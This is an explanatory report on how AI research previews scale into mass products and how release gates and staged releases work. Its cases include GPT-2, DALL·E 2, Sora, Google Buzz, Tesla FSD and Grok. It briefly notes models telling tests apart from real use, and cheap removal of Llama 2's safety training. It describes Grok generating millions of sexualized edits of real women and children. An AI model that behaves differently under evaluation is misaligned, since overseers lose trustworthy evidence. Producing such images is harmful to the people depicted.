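# How Research Previews of AI Systems Became Mass Products, and How Release Decisions Are Made

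## What a research preview is and what a release gate does

A research preview is an early release of a computer system that its maker describes as unfinished and offers in order to learn from its use. Software companies also label releases as demos, betas or experiments, and they used several of these labels long before they sold artificial intelligence. People who sign up for a system with one of these labels should expect faults, sudden changes and perhaps an early end to the service. But the label does not limit how many people can sign up. A company can open a preview to everyone with an email address, as OpenAI did with the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and the number of users then depends on demand.

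Any limit on a research preview has to come from outside the preview itself, usually from a release gate, which is a review that a system must pass before its maker releases it or opens it to more people. Companies differ a great deal in what triggers this review and in whether a refusal delays the launch.

### The release labels

Each company writes its own definitions. Common usage looks roughly like this:

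| Label | What the maker offers | Usual access | Usual support | Usual price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demo | A showing of what a system can do | From an invited audience to an open web page | None, and no promise that it will last | Free |
| Experiment | A prototype, for feedback | A small group, or anyone who opts in | None | Often free |
| Research preview | An unfinished system, for learning | Whatever the maker decides | Little or none | Free or paid |
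| Beta | A nearly finished product, for wider testing | Wide, sometimes with a waitlist | Usually none by contract | Free or paid |
| General availability | A finished, supported service | Everyone, in principle | Full, often with guarantees | A published price |

In *And then there were two* (2020), Google Cloud reduced its four launch stages to two, preview and general availability. It described a stage as a signal of a product's readiness for production, support, polish and price, but did not list audience size among these. Google Cloud offers no technical support or service-level agreement (a contractual promise on matters such as uptime) for previews. It intends them for test environments unless it states otherwise, and they last about six months on average.

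Google uses "preview" differently for its Gemini models than in some other parts of the company. Developers can use preview versions of Gemini in production, usually for a fee, but Google may set tighter limits on how many requests a customer can send and can withdraw the models with two weeks' notice. It uses "experimental" for models that it releases to collect feedback and considers unsuitable for production. Google Maps uses "experimental" for prototypes that the company has no obligation to support.

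Some companies do limit the number of users in their definition of a preview. GitHub (2024), the code-hosting service, replaced "alpha" and "beta" with several kinds of preview. Its technical previews are for experiments and research projects and go to a limited number of customers. Its public previews may be open to everyone or have a waitlist.

The November 2026 version of OpenAI's *Service terms* applies the same conditions to alpha, preview, early access and beta releases. The company offers them all "as-is" and disclaims every warranty it legally can, including any that the service will reach general availability or that users' content will stay secure. It also will not cover customers against legal claims. The clause does not limit the number of users, and OpenAI sets any such limit separately. For example, OpenAI's *Early access terms* required safety researchers to apply for access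 to forthcoming models such as o3-mini and forbade them to share that access. Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6* that the company opened the model only to a small group of partners in June 2026.

General availability (GA) doesn't guarantee a mass audience either, because access rules can still limit who can use a system. OpenAI's release notes page *Note de lansare* (2026) lists a payment feature, ChatGPT Wallet, as "GA", but the company is rolling it out gradually and only to adult Pro subscribers in the United States who have an eligible card.

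### Models and products

Reviewers also have to decide whether they are reviewing a model, which is the trained program that turns an input into an output, or the product people use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives GPT-5 as an example of a model. It classes ChatGPT as a system because it combines several models with a chat interface, web access and links to other applications.

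An AI model and the product built on it can change separately. A company can give a chatbot web access without changing the underlying model, so a rule that requires review only for new models would miss the added feature. It can also put a new model into a product that already has hundreds of millions of users, which a rule covering only new products would miss.

### The four parts of a release gate

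Every release gate has four parts: a trigger, which starts the review; the evidence reviewers examine; a decider, the person or body that rules on the release; and the power to stop. That power depends on whether the decider's "no" is binding or only advice.

Suppose a company builds a chatbot and plans a preview for 1,000 testers. Its rules require a review before any new model goes to outsiders, so the preview triggers one. The evidence comes from two weeks of red teaming, in which people try to make the system misbehave. A vice president for products decides whether to launch. The head of safety can object but cannot block the launch, so the power to stop it is weak. The vice president approves, and in the first week the testers hold 35,000 conversations, five a day each, without a serious failure. Then someone posts the sign-up link, the company lets people in, and a week later the preview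 has a million users.

Under the rule of three, a statistical rule of thumb, if *n* independent trials produce no failures, one can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. For the test week's 35,000 conversations, that limit is roughly 1 in 12,000. At a rate just under it, a million users having five conversations a day would encounter about 430 serious failures daily. The true number may be zero, but nobody at the company knows, and the estimate assumes that strangers use the chatbot just as the testers did.

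No one in this story has broken a rule. The model hasn't changed, so nothing triggers a new review, and an approval for 1,000 people has become an approval for a million. A rule that paused sign-ups at 10,000 and again at 100,000, until reviewers had read the results so far and the head of safety had agreed to continue, would have changed the outcome. It would have made this a staged release, in which a company opens a system to successively larger groups and makes a decision between stages, instead of a gradual rollout that only spreads one launch over more days.

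### Which releases a company can take back

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Irene Solaiman, 2023) sets out six levels of access to an AI system. At the first and most closed level, nobody outside the developer can use the system, and outsiders may not know it exists. The second is gradual or staged release. The third is hosted access, where people use a website or app that runs on the developer's servers. The fourth is access through an API (application programming interface), which lets other programs send requests to the model. At the fifth, people can download the model's weights, the numbers produced by training. The sixth, fully open release, adds everything else, including the training data. Each step toward openness makes it easier for outsiders to audit and study a system and harder for the developer to control its risks. Solaiman treats gating, the choice of who may use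 a system, as a separate decision that can apply to hosted, API or downloadable access.

A developer can reverse a release made through hosting or an API. According to Toh and Jain (2026) in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, the developer can still monitor use, cap it, revoke access, update the safeguards or shut the model down. Access restrictions are imperfect because users share passwords and screens, as Solaiman points out, but the developer can still turn off the server.

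A company loses control of a model's weights once people download them. Hosting platforms can delete their copies, and Bengio and colleagues say this deters many casual users. But anyone who kept the file can still run it, alter it and share it. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of a version of Meta's Llama 2 for under $200 of computing. The model in use a month after release may therefore differ from the one the company tested.

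A developer can reverse a staged release only to the extent that it has kept the weights in house. Solaiman recounts that OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019 and researched possible harms between stages. OpenAI could have stopped at any size but could not have recalled those already released. Stability AI planned to host its image generator Stable Diffusion before releasing the weights, but someone leaked them after 12 days.

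### Collingridge's dilemma

A company can switch off a hosted system in minutes, but by the time it does, people may have built their work around it. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early in a technology's life, society can change it easily but cannot foresee its effects well enough to know what to change. Later the effects are plain, but industry and daily life depend on the technology so heavily that change is slow and expensive. Collingridge did not expect better forecasting to solve this. He advised people who must decide without knowing the effects to prefer options they can easily correct, and to keep looking for signs that they chose wrongly.

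The preview with a million users went from easy to change to hard to change in a week. Real products have the same problem. Bengio and colleagues observe that repairs after deployment disrupt operations, especially when many industries rely on a few models. They describe a similar "evidence dilemma" for governments, which may entrench useless rules if they act early and leave the public exposed if they wait for proof. Staged release follows Collingridge's advice fairly closely, because developers learn about the system while few people depend on it.

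### The argument over iterative deployment

Iterative deployment is the policy of releasing early and often so that real use reveals problems that tests miss. OpenAI is its best-known advocate. OpenAI's *Language model safety and misuse* says that two years of outside access to its models, starting with developers and researchers in June 2020, gave the company insights it could not have gained otherwise. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* argues that a gradual transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can match people at all cognitive tasks, would give people and institutions time to adapt the economy and put regulation in place. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* bases the policy on a view of progress as continuous. On that view, each system is a modest step beyond the last, and the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one.

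Research from outside the company supports the claim about tests. Bengio and colleagues describe a medical study in which models with strong benchmark scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. In another study, researchers tuned models to sound warm, which made them 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories, while their benchmark scores barely changed. The second study is weaker support for early release, because better tests could also catch the fault.

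OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a newer example, involving a model the company had trained for long-running tasks. During limited internal use, staff saw failures that the existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring based on those failures, and then restored limited access. The company took the episode as support for iterative deployment. The episode supports small stages at least as well, because OpenAI learned all of this before any public release.

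Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wants to give each generation of models to a hundred million or more users as soon as possible and watch where alignment and security fail. Huxiu's *奥特曼最新采访* (2026) summarizes the August 2026 interview in which he made this argument. He said that nobody can solve such problems cut off from reality, and that people who predicted doomsday should revise their forecasts because it has not arrived. Releasing a model to more people does help reveal rare failures. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, the 1,000 testers in the example would take more than five years, on average, to encounter it, while a million users would encounter it every other day. But those exposed to the failure would then be ordinary users. The absence of a catastrophe so far is also weak evidence about the next model if that model can do things its predecessors could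 not.

One objection to research previews is that they turn users into test subjects. An opinion writer in The Hill parodied the practice by imagining a drug company announcing that the best way to address its drug's known safety issues is for people to start taking it. Drug makers must make a case for safety and effectiveness before general sale. The comparison is a little unfair, because a drug has a defined use and dose, whereas no trial could cover everything people do with a chatbot. Drug trials also involve people, but researchers enlarge them in phases, tell participants what they are testing, and stop if serious harm appears. Users of a public preview typically get a warning about mistakes and a page of disclaimers. Other people affected by the system, such as someone whose face appears in a fake sexual image, haven't even accepted any terms.

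OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* presents the company's initial refusal to release GPT-2 as an instance of "outsized caution". Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history (Fortune, 2025). He argued that its reasoning favors release unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. If he is right, poor testing makes a system more likely to pass the gate, because a company that tests poorly is less likely to find such evidence.

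### Staged release in 2026

Bengio and colleagues list staged release as an established way to reduce risk. A company that opens a model to progressively larger groups may find malfunctions before everyone has access, and it has more ways to respond to any misuse. Bengio and colleagues are cautious about how well risk management works in practice, because few companies report incidents in a way that would let anyone measure it. They also find that tests before release have become less reliable, because models more often distinguish tests from real use. This makes evidence from a small first stage more valuable.

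The written rules that companies have adopted mostly depend on what a model can do rather than how many people use it. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks, which link a model's dangerous capabilities to the safeguards it needs before use or release. Many of the actions in them are "if-then" commitments. For instance, if a model could meaningfully help novices make biological weapons, the company tightens security and monitors use in real time. These commitments have had some effect. Several developers added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold. But under a capability-based rule, a model below the threshold can go from a thousand users to a hundred million without a new review.

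The developer usually also decides whether to release the system. Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for validating, before release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable. They add that a company that delays a launch for more testing may lose market share to a less cautious competitor.

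## Beta software before chatbots: Gmail, Google Buzz and Tesla's driver assistance

Google kept its email service, Gmail, in beta for five years with little harm. In 2010 it added a social network, Buzz, to Gmail after testing it only on its own staff, and the launch led to 20 years of outside audits. Tesla's beta driver-assistance software ran on public roads, where a regulator could demand a recall.

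### Gmail's five years in beta

Gmail opened in April 2004 as an invitation-only beta. Google let anyone join from February 2007 but kept the beta label until July 7, 2009.

Many businesses relied on the beta by then. Google offered Gmail to organizations in a package called Google Apps, along with its calendar, document and chat programs. According to Google's *Paving the road to Apps adoption in large enterprises* (2009), 1.75 million businesses used the package. Gmail was still a beta, but these customers had guarantees that normally come with general availability. The package had included a service-level agreement and round-the-clock support since 2007, according to a Google announcement reposted by PlaceofDis, a member of the MacRumors forum.

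Google's representatives gave explanations for the long beta that are hard to reconcile. *Google Apps Gets Serious, Drops Beta Tag* (Torrens, 2009) quotes a spokesman, Andrew Kovacs, as saying that Google had a "unique definition" of beta that amounted to meeting very high internal standards. In Northwestern University's *Google Apps no longer in Beta* (2009), Dave Armstrong, a marketing manager, said that the company had wanted people to know it was constantly improving the products. Matt Glotzbach, a director of product management, admitted to The New York Times, in a comment repeated by The Next Web, that Google had never had consistent policies or definitions for betas. Glotzbach's explanation fits the history best, since the label remained after Google ended invitations and introduced its first service guarantees. The timing of the label's removal probably had more to do with sales.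 Windows Central's *ZOMG! Google Apps out of beta!* quotes Google as saying that large enterprises were not keen to run their business on software that sounded like a trial.

Gmail did have a kind of release gate, but it applied to leaving beta. Armstrong said that each product team set its own criteria, including usability and readiness. A team that found its product unready could keep the "beta" label, but this would not have reduced the number of users.

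Tim O'Reilly, a publisher of computer books, had already offered a rationale for the practice in *What Is Web 2.0* (2005), which describes internet software as a service rather than a packaged product. Companies that sold programs on discs had to finish them first, because every repair meant sending out another disc, but a company that runs a program on its own servers can change it daily and see how people use each new feature. O'Reilly concluded that such companies should treat users as co-developers and keep their products in "perpetual beta", and he gave Gmail as an example of a service that might carry a beta label for years.

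Iterative deployment rests on much the same reasoning as a beta release. Both work well when a fault does users little harm and the harm ends once the company fixes it. Most potential faults in Gmail, such as a slow page or a broken button, were of this kind. But when a fault reveals a secret, fixing it doesn't undo the disclosure.

### How Google Buzz exposed people's contacts

Google launched Buzz, a social network, inside Gmail in February 2010. A new social network is of little use to people without connections on it, and Google already knew whom its users emailed. Buzz therefore created users' networks from their Gmail contacts, according to MediaPost's *Buzz*.

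The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, later described how Google launched Buzz. On launch day, Gmail users saw a message with two buttons, "Sweet! Check out Buzz" and "Nah, go to my inbox." People who chose the first were asked how they wanted to appear to others, which suggested that they could control what became public. But Google did not adequately tell them that Buzz would, by default, publish the names of the people they emailed most. Google also enrolled some of those who clicked "Nah" in certain Buzz features. A third option, "Turn Off Buzz", did not fully remove people from the network, and the privacy controls were confusing and hard to find.

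Thousands of people complained. The contacts that Buzz exposed included ex-spouses, patients, students, employers and competitors. A list of the people someone writes to most can reveal much more to a stranger than a single name from an address book. A therapist's list, for instance, might consist largely of patients. Within days, Google changed Buzz to suggest people to follow instead of adding them automatically. This protected later users, but not those whose lists others had already seen.

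Google tested Buzz on its own staff before the launch but skipped the trials with outside testers that it used for many other services. Todd Jackson, the product manager, told the BBC that month that feedback from 20,000 employees was not the same as feedback from Gmail's users at large.

The staff probably missed the problem because an employee's most frequent contacts at work are usually colleagues, and other colleagues learn nothing from seeing their names. By the rule of three, the failure rate after 20,000 trials without a serious failure is probably below about 1 in 6,700, but only for people whose mail resembles a Google employee's. Testing with another 20,000 employees would have halved that limit and very likely still missed the cases involving ex-spouses and patients.

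Google could also have found the fault without any testers. It had decided that Buzz would make users' frequent contacts public, but its privacy policy promised to ask for consent before using information for a new purpose. A reviewer who compared the plan with the policy should have noticed the conflict.

### What the settlement required

The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, complained to the FTC shortly after the launch. In March 2011 Google agreed to settle charges that it had deceived users and broken its own privacy promises, and the FTC later approved the settlement 4 to 0. Google did not admit in the settlement that it had broken the law.

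The settlement barred Google from misrepresenting how it handles personal information. It also required the company to get users' consent before any product change that would share their information with third parties contrary to an earlier promise. Google had to set up a comprehensive privacy program, the first time an FTC settlement had required one of a company. Independent auditors were to assess its practices every two years for 20 years. Privacy International's *FTC consent decree and Google's Buzz social media integration* gives the end date as 2031. Each violation of the final order could cost Google up to $16,000.

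These terms left the decision to launch with Google. The consent rule came closest to a release gate, since a particular kind of product change would trigger it and users could refuse consent. The auditors had no such role, and because they visited every two years, they might first look at a product long after it had reached millions of people.

Google had started to build an internal privacy review before the settlement, partly because of a separate scandal over its Street View cars, which had collected data from private Wi-Fi networks. In October 2010 it put Alma Whitten in charge of privacy across engineering and product management. It also required the leader of every engineering project to keep a privacy design document, which managers and an internal audit team would check. Such a requirement might well have exposed Buzz's privacy problems before launch, because someone would have had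 to write down what the product did with personal data.

The review did not prevent another serious lapse. In August 2012 Google paid $22.5 million to settle FTC charges that it had violated the Buzz order. It had told users of Apple's Safari browser that it would not place tracking cookies on their devices, but placed them anyway. It is hard to judge how many bad launches the review did prevent, because projects that are changed or canceled before release rarely leave a public trace. The penalty shows that the order gave the FTC more leverage than it had in 2010, when Google was not yet under an order.

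### Tesla's beta and the 2023 recall

Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta, or FSD Beta, put people at risk who had never agreed to use it, including pedestrians. The software steers, brakes and accelerates on city streets while the driver watches and takes over when necessary. This is Level 2 automation on the scale drawn up by the standards body SAE, and the driver remains responsible at all times. Tesla released the beta to a small group of customers in October 2020 and opened it to everyone in North America who had bought the option in November 2022. Drivers had to accept their duty to supervise the software before they first used it.

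American carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does not approve a car before it goes on sale, but it can investigate afterward and order a recall if it finds a safety defect. Michigan Public (2023) reported that the agency tested FSD Beta as part of an investigation and found an "unreasonable risk to motor vehicle safety" because the software did not follow traffic laws well enough.

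On January 25, 2023, NHTSA asked Tesla to file a recall. Tesla disagreed with the agency's analysis but decided on February 7 to conduct a voluntary recall. Its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), covers 362,758 vehicles that had the software or were about to receive it. Tesla described four situations in which the car might break traffic laws or customs before some drivers stepped in:

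- going through certain intersections on a yellow light that had been showing for a while
- the length of its stop at some stop signs, particularly with no other road users around
- adjusting its speed in certain zones where the limit varies
- leaving certain turn-only lanes to continue straight ahead

Tesla knew of 18 warranty claims that might be related and of no injuries or deaths. As a remedy, it sent the cars a free software update over the air.

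NHTSA got Tesla's agreement in 13 days, even though the company thought the agency was wrong. The FTC took more than a year to reach its settlement with Google. The FTC built its Buzz case on promises that Google had broken, so it has less to charge when a company promises less. The law NHTSA enforces lets it act on a safety risk regardless of what the manufacturer has said about its product.

### Where the Tesla investigations stand in 2026

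Tesla has since dropped "beta" from the software's name and now calls it Full Self-Driving (Supervised), according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. The driver must still watch the road. NHTSA's investigations cover versions under both names.

One of them concerns crashes in sun glare, fog and airborne dust. Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021 to rely on cameras alone, and it added software meant to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system either failed to detect the conditions or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla started work on an improvement in June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash from the previous November. By Tesla's analysis, the improvement might have affected three of the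 nine crashes. NHTSA suspects there were other crashes it does not know about, because gaps in Tesla's data made them hard to identify consistently.

NHTSA raised this investigation to an engineering analysis, a more serious stage, in March 2026. It now covers 3.2 million vehicles, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*. That is almost nine times as many as the 2023 recall covered.

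In July the agency sent Tesla a list of questions, with answers due on August 12. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks why a 2024 update changed a warning about degraded performance from red to yellow and removed its chime. It also asks whether Tesla plans to file a recall for each relevant change to the software and, if not, on what technical or legal grounds. Tesla must also explain 15 of its public statements. In one, a driver asked about texting with FSD on, and Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". Failure to respond could cost Tesla up to $27,874 per violation per day, to a maximum of about $139 million.

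A second investigation concerns the same subject as the recall. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) covers an estimated 2.88 million vehicles and counts 58 incidents, including 14 crashes with 23 injuries and no deaths. Most reports involve cars that ran red lights or moved into oncoming lanes. Several describe cars that drove straight on from a turn-only lane, which resembles one of the four faults Tesla had agreed to fix in 2023. Those reports alone do not prove that the fix failed, because Tesla has replaced the software many times since then. In December 2025 the agency asked Tesla, in *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), for information about how the system detects and responds to signals, signs and lane markings.

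Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, reported in November on three deadly crashes in which either FSD or Autopilot, Tesla's more basic driver assistance, was in use. A report that a system was on does not establish that it caused the crash, and redactions in the federal records make it difficult for outsiders to find out whether it did.

Tesla has begun to remove the human supervisor. On September 3, 2026, it put a small number of Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals, into commercial service in Austin, Texas. Tesla had certified the cars itself, and NHTSA opened an audit of that certification on the day of the launch (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). In October, NHTSA began to assess a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed through school zones (*Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026).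 NHTSA can force a company to answer questions and repair its cars, but in both cases passengers were riding before it began its review.

### How far the cases carry over to AI models

Buzz is a good guide to decisions about the product around an AI model, such as what data a chatbot stores or whether its conversations are public by default. Reviewers can read these rules before launch and object to them, just as someone could have objected to Buzz. But the model's behavior comes from training, so no design document can state everything the chatbot will say, and reviewers have to try the model to find out what it does.

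FSD is the closer comparison to chatbots because it also depends on what software learned from data. But NHTSA could judge FSD against existing traffic law, and an inspector can see whether a car stopped at a red light. No equivalent set of rules covers all of a chatbot's conversations. The same answer about drug doses may help a nurse and endanger someone in a crisis, and the conversation may not show which of them is asking.

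A rare failure can take a great deal of driving to reveal. Americans, for example, die in road crashes at a rate of roughly one per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a company would need about 300 million miles without a death to be 95 percent confident that its software has a lower death rate. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take almost 14 years to cover that distance, and strictly speaking each major update would restart the count. Tesla has boasted that its worldwide fleet covers half a million miles every three and a half minutes, or 300 million in 35 hours. That mileage appears to include ordinary human driving.

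The scale of that task does not excuse the faults in the 2023 recall. They were common enough for NHTSA to find in its own tests, so Tesla could presumably have found them before it opened the beta to every buyer. A company can fairly say that only mass use will reveal one-in-a-hundred-million failures, but it still has to test for one-in-a-thousand failures before a wide release.

Repairs are also less certain in a trained system. When Google stopped Buzz from adding contacts automatically, it could check the new rule directly. Retraining a model to correct one behavior can make another worse, which software engineers call a regression. In its July letter, NHTSA noted that Tesla often uses that word in internal documents and asked what the company means by it. The risk of regressions is a reason to review AI models when they are updated as well as when they are launched. The yellow warning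 is a reason to review interface changes too, since Tesla could weaken an alert without changing the software that drives the car.

Tesla also relied on its customers to catch mistakes, as chatbot companies do when they warn users to check the answers. NHTSA thinks some drivers in the low-visibility crashes may not have realized that the system was working poorly or that they needed to intervene. Someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject may have no way to notice an error, whereas a driver can at least see the road.

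Harm from a chatbot is also harder to count than harm from driver assistance. A crash leaves a damaged car and often a police report, and a standing federal order requires carmakers to report certain crashes that involve driver assistance, though NHTSA still believes it missed some. Bad medical advice or a conversation that deepens someone's delusion may leave no record outside the chat. When ChatGPT opened to the public in November 2022, no American agency had the power to recall it.

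## Image generators from DALL·E 2 to Grok

Image generators make pictures from written descriptions or edit pictures that users supply. In 2022, OpenAI first gave 200 people access to DALL·E 2, then took almost six months to open it to everyone. OpenAI had developed this gradual method three years earlier for a model that writes text. In December 2025, the social network X added a button that let users edit pictures on the site with the chatbot Grok, which produced millions of sexualized images in less than two weeks.

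### GPT-2's four stages

Staged release of AI models began with GPT-2, which continues whatever text a user gives it. OpenAI announced the model on February 14, 2019, but withheld the full version, which had 1.5 billion parameters, and published one less than a tenth that size. The company feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online and automate spam and abuse. It called the decision an experiment and admitted that it might be wrong, but argued that AI researchers would eventually need shared rules about what to publish.

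OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August and the full model on November 5. Between releases, it worked with outside researchers. A team at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of articles written by GPT-2. The full model averaged 6.91 out of 10, only slightly above the next-largest version's 6.72. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies found that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda. OpenAI also built a detector that recognized the full model's writing about 95 percent of the time, but considered it too unreliable to use alone. OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse.

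The Cornell result was a fairly good reason to go ahead, since the public already had a model that was almost as convincing. The lack of known misuse was weaker evidence, because machine-written spam is hard to recognize and outsiders had only the smaller versions for most of those nine months.

Anima Anandkumar, who directed machine learning research at Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and said the delay obstructed scientists who needed the model to check the company's claims. Other critics doubted that the delay would achieve much, because anyone with enough money could build a copy. In August 2019 Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, graduate students at Brown University, published a model of the same size that they had trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. OpenAI had by then kept such a model from the public for about six months, which gave its research partners time to work.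 After August, withholding the official version probably prevented little harm.

### DALL·E 2's growth from 200 users

OpenAI kept DALL·E 2 on its own servers. Its stages differed in the number of users, while everyone used much the same model.

| Date in 2022 | Who could use DALL·E 2 | Main safety measures | Evidence that OpenAI published |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users | Training data without the most explicit images; a request not to share realistic faces | A document on risks and limitations, with findings from outside red teamers |
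| From May 18 | Up to 1,000 more people a week | Better text filters and automated detection | The share of images flagged and the share confirmed as violations |
| July | A million people invited from the waitlist | Rejection of uploads with realistic faces and of public figures' likenesses; a technique to reduce bias | One result from an internal test of that technique |
| From September 28 | Anyone who signed up | Stronger filters against sexual and violent content; new ways to detect misuse | Numbers of users and images |

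OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) dates the first preview to March in its timeline but to April elsewhere on the page. OpenAI's earlier posts also give April.

After the first month, OpenAI reported that users had made more than 3 million images (Jang, 2022, *DALL·E 2 research preview update*). Less than 0.05 percent of the images downloaded or shared publicly were flagged as possible violations of the content policy. Human reviewers confirmed about 30 percent of those flags, and OpenAI deactivated the associated accounts. Together, these percentages imply a confirmed violation in fewer than about 1 in 6,700 downloaded or shared images.

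That rate came from an unusually cooperative group. OpenAI had picked the first users and asked them not to share realistic images with faces, a request that Jang thought had limited the harm. The rate also leaves out violations that nobody flagged. By late September, 1.5 million people were making 2 million images a day. At the May rate, that volume could have produced up to 300 confirmed violations a day if people had downloaded or shared every image. Later users may well have behaved worse than the first ones, but OpenAI gave no new rate when it dropped the waitlist.

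The stages were also very uneven in size. At 1,000 people a week, OpenAI could have added only about 9,000 by July 20, when it announced a beta with paid credits and began inviting a million people from the waitlist. That step multiplied the audience by roughly a hundred. Jang had written in May that OpenAI hoped to admit people faster as it gained confidence in its safety system, but had not said what results would justify speeding up or require a pause.

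Two days before the beta, OpenAI attributed that confidence to several safety changes. The system now rejected uploaded pictures containing realistic faces, as well as attempts to depict celebrities and prominent politicians. OpenAI had also made its filters more accurate and refined its monitoring.

OpenAI announced a measure against bias at the same time. Early users' reports of biased images had helped the company design and test it. When a prompt described a person without stating race or gender, such as "firefighter", the system would now produce a more varied set of people. In OpenAI's internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds. The company did not give the starting rate, so the share could have risen from 1 to 12 percent or from 8 to 96 percent.

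On September 19, nine days before it opened DALL·E 2 to everyone, OpenAI began letting users upload and edit pictures of real people. It relied on its improved filters to block sexual, political and violent results. This order was sensible because OpenAI kept real faces out while it was learning how people misused the system, then allowed them once it had better filters. But OpenAI made every decision itself, and nobody outside the company could have delayed any stage of the release.

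### How Midjourney and Stable Diffusion changed the value of waiting

OpenAI already had competitors when it invited a million people to use DALL·E 2. Midjourney, a small independent laboratory, released its image generator through the chat service Discord on July 12, 2022, in what it called an open beta. Anyone could try it without waiting for approval. The following month, Stability AI let anyone download Stable Diffusion's weights, which had already leaked. The model could run on a good home graphics card, and users could remove its filter against sexual images with a small change to the code.

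Delaying a release prevents harm only to the extent that people can't do the same harm with another tool. Before July, someone without access to DALL·E 2 who wanted a convincing fake photograph had few easy alternatives. By September, the same person could download Stable Diffusion and use it with no filter. The waitlist therefore did less for safety than before, and it was worse for business because each week of waiting gave people another reason to try a rival.

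OpenAI dropped the waitlist for DALL·E 2 37 days after Stability AI officially released Stable Diffusion. OpenAI credited its improved safety systems and did not mention competition. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that competition played a part.

Midjourney hosted its generator, so it could restrict access after release. In March 2023, as fake pictures of Donald Trump's arrest and of Pope Francis in a white puffer coat spread online, the company ended its free trials, citing heavy demand and abuse. Stability AI could not restrict the copies of Stable Diffusion that people had already downloaded.

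DALL·E 2's filters were still useful after Stable Diffusion was released. Someone determined to make abusive images might install a program and alter its code, but most people never would. A popular service can therefore cause a great deal of new harm by making such images easy to produce, even if people could already make them in other ways.

### The Sora app

OpenAI launched Sora, a video app, in the United States and Canada on September 30, 2025. People needed an invitation to join, but users could invite others, and the app had a million downloads in less than five days.

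From the start, Sora let users record their own face and voice and choose who could put them in videos, and OpenAI tried to block videos of living people who had not agreed. But copyrighted characters could appear unless their owners objected, and the app soon filled with them. Within days, Sam Altman promised rights holders more control, closer to requiring their permission first. In October, OpenAI also stopped users from depicting Martin Luther King Jr. after his estate complained about disrespectful videos.

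As with Google Buzz, a reviewer could have foreseen both problems before the app had any users. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it was closing the app.

### The edit button on X

Grok is the chatbot of xAI, an AI company founded by Elon Musk that owned X at the time. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, has since become the parent of both, and xAI now calls itself SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI. Grok has its own app and website, as well as a public account on X. Users can reply to someone's photo and ask the account to change it, and the result appears publicly.

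xAI had already made sexual content a selling point. It introduced a "Spicy Mode" for such material in August 2025, according to TechSpot. Then, on December 29, X gave users a feature for altering photos, as The Independent recounts. A single click on a picture opened the editor, and Ynetnews' *'Grok can put a bikini on anything'* explains that users needed no permission from the picture's owner.

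On December 31, Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. The Grok account posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from then through January 8, up from 311,762 in the nine days before, according to *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). Many users were asking Grok to remove clothing from real photos of women and children.

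X was monitoring its traffic. On January 6, its head of product, Nikita Bier, said that four days that month had brought the highest engagement in the company's history, though he did not mention the images. X therefore had the data to run a release gate that paused the feature after a sudden rise in volume. On January 3, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quoted a post from the Grok account that acknowledged "lapses in safeguards" and promised an urgent fix. The post is poor evidence of what xAI's staff knew, because the chatbot normally writes the account's posts, but the problem was plainly public by then.

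Other tools for undressing people in photos already existed, but Imran Ahmed, chief executive of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a research and campaign group, told Conger and colleagues that none had Grok's distribution, ease of use or integration into a large platform. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes, hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. Videos and still images are not directly comparable, but a button on a popular site clearly reached far more people than a specialist forum. This difference in reach is the main weakness in the argument that a company may as well release a feature because people can find it elsewhere.

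### Two estimates of the sexualized images

The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate each estimated how many of the images were sexualized. Both used AI models to classify images, because more than four million were too many to review by hand.

For the Times, Conger and colleagues examined 525,000 images that the Grok account posted from January 1 to 7. They used one model to find images that contained women and another to classify those images as sexual or not, then checked a selection themselves. They concluded that at least 41 percent of the posts, or about 1.8 million of the 4.4 million, most likely showed sexualized images of women, and they described this estimate as conservative.

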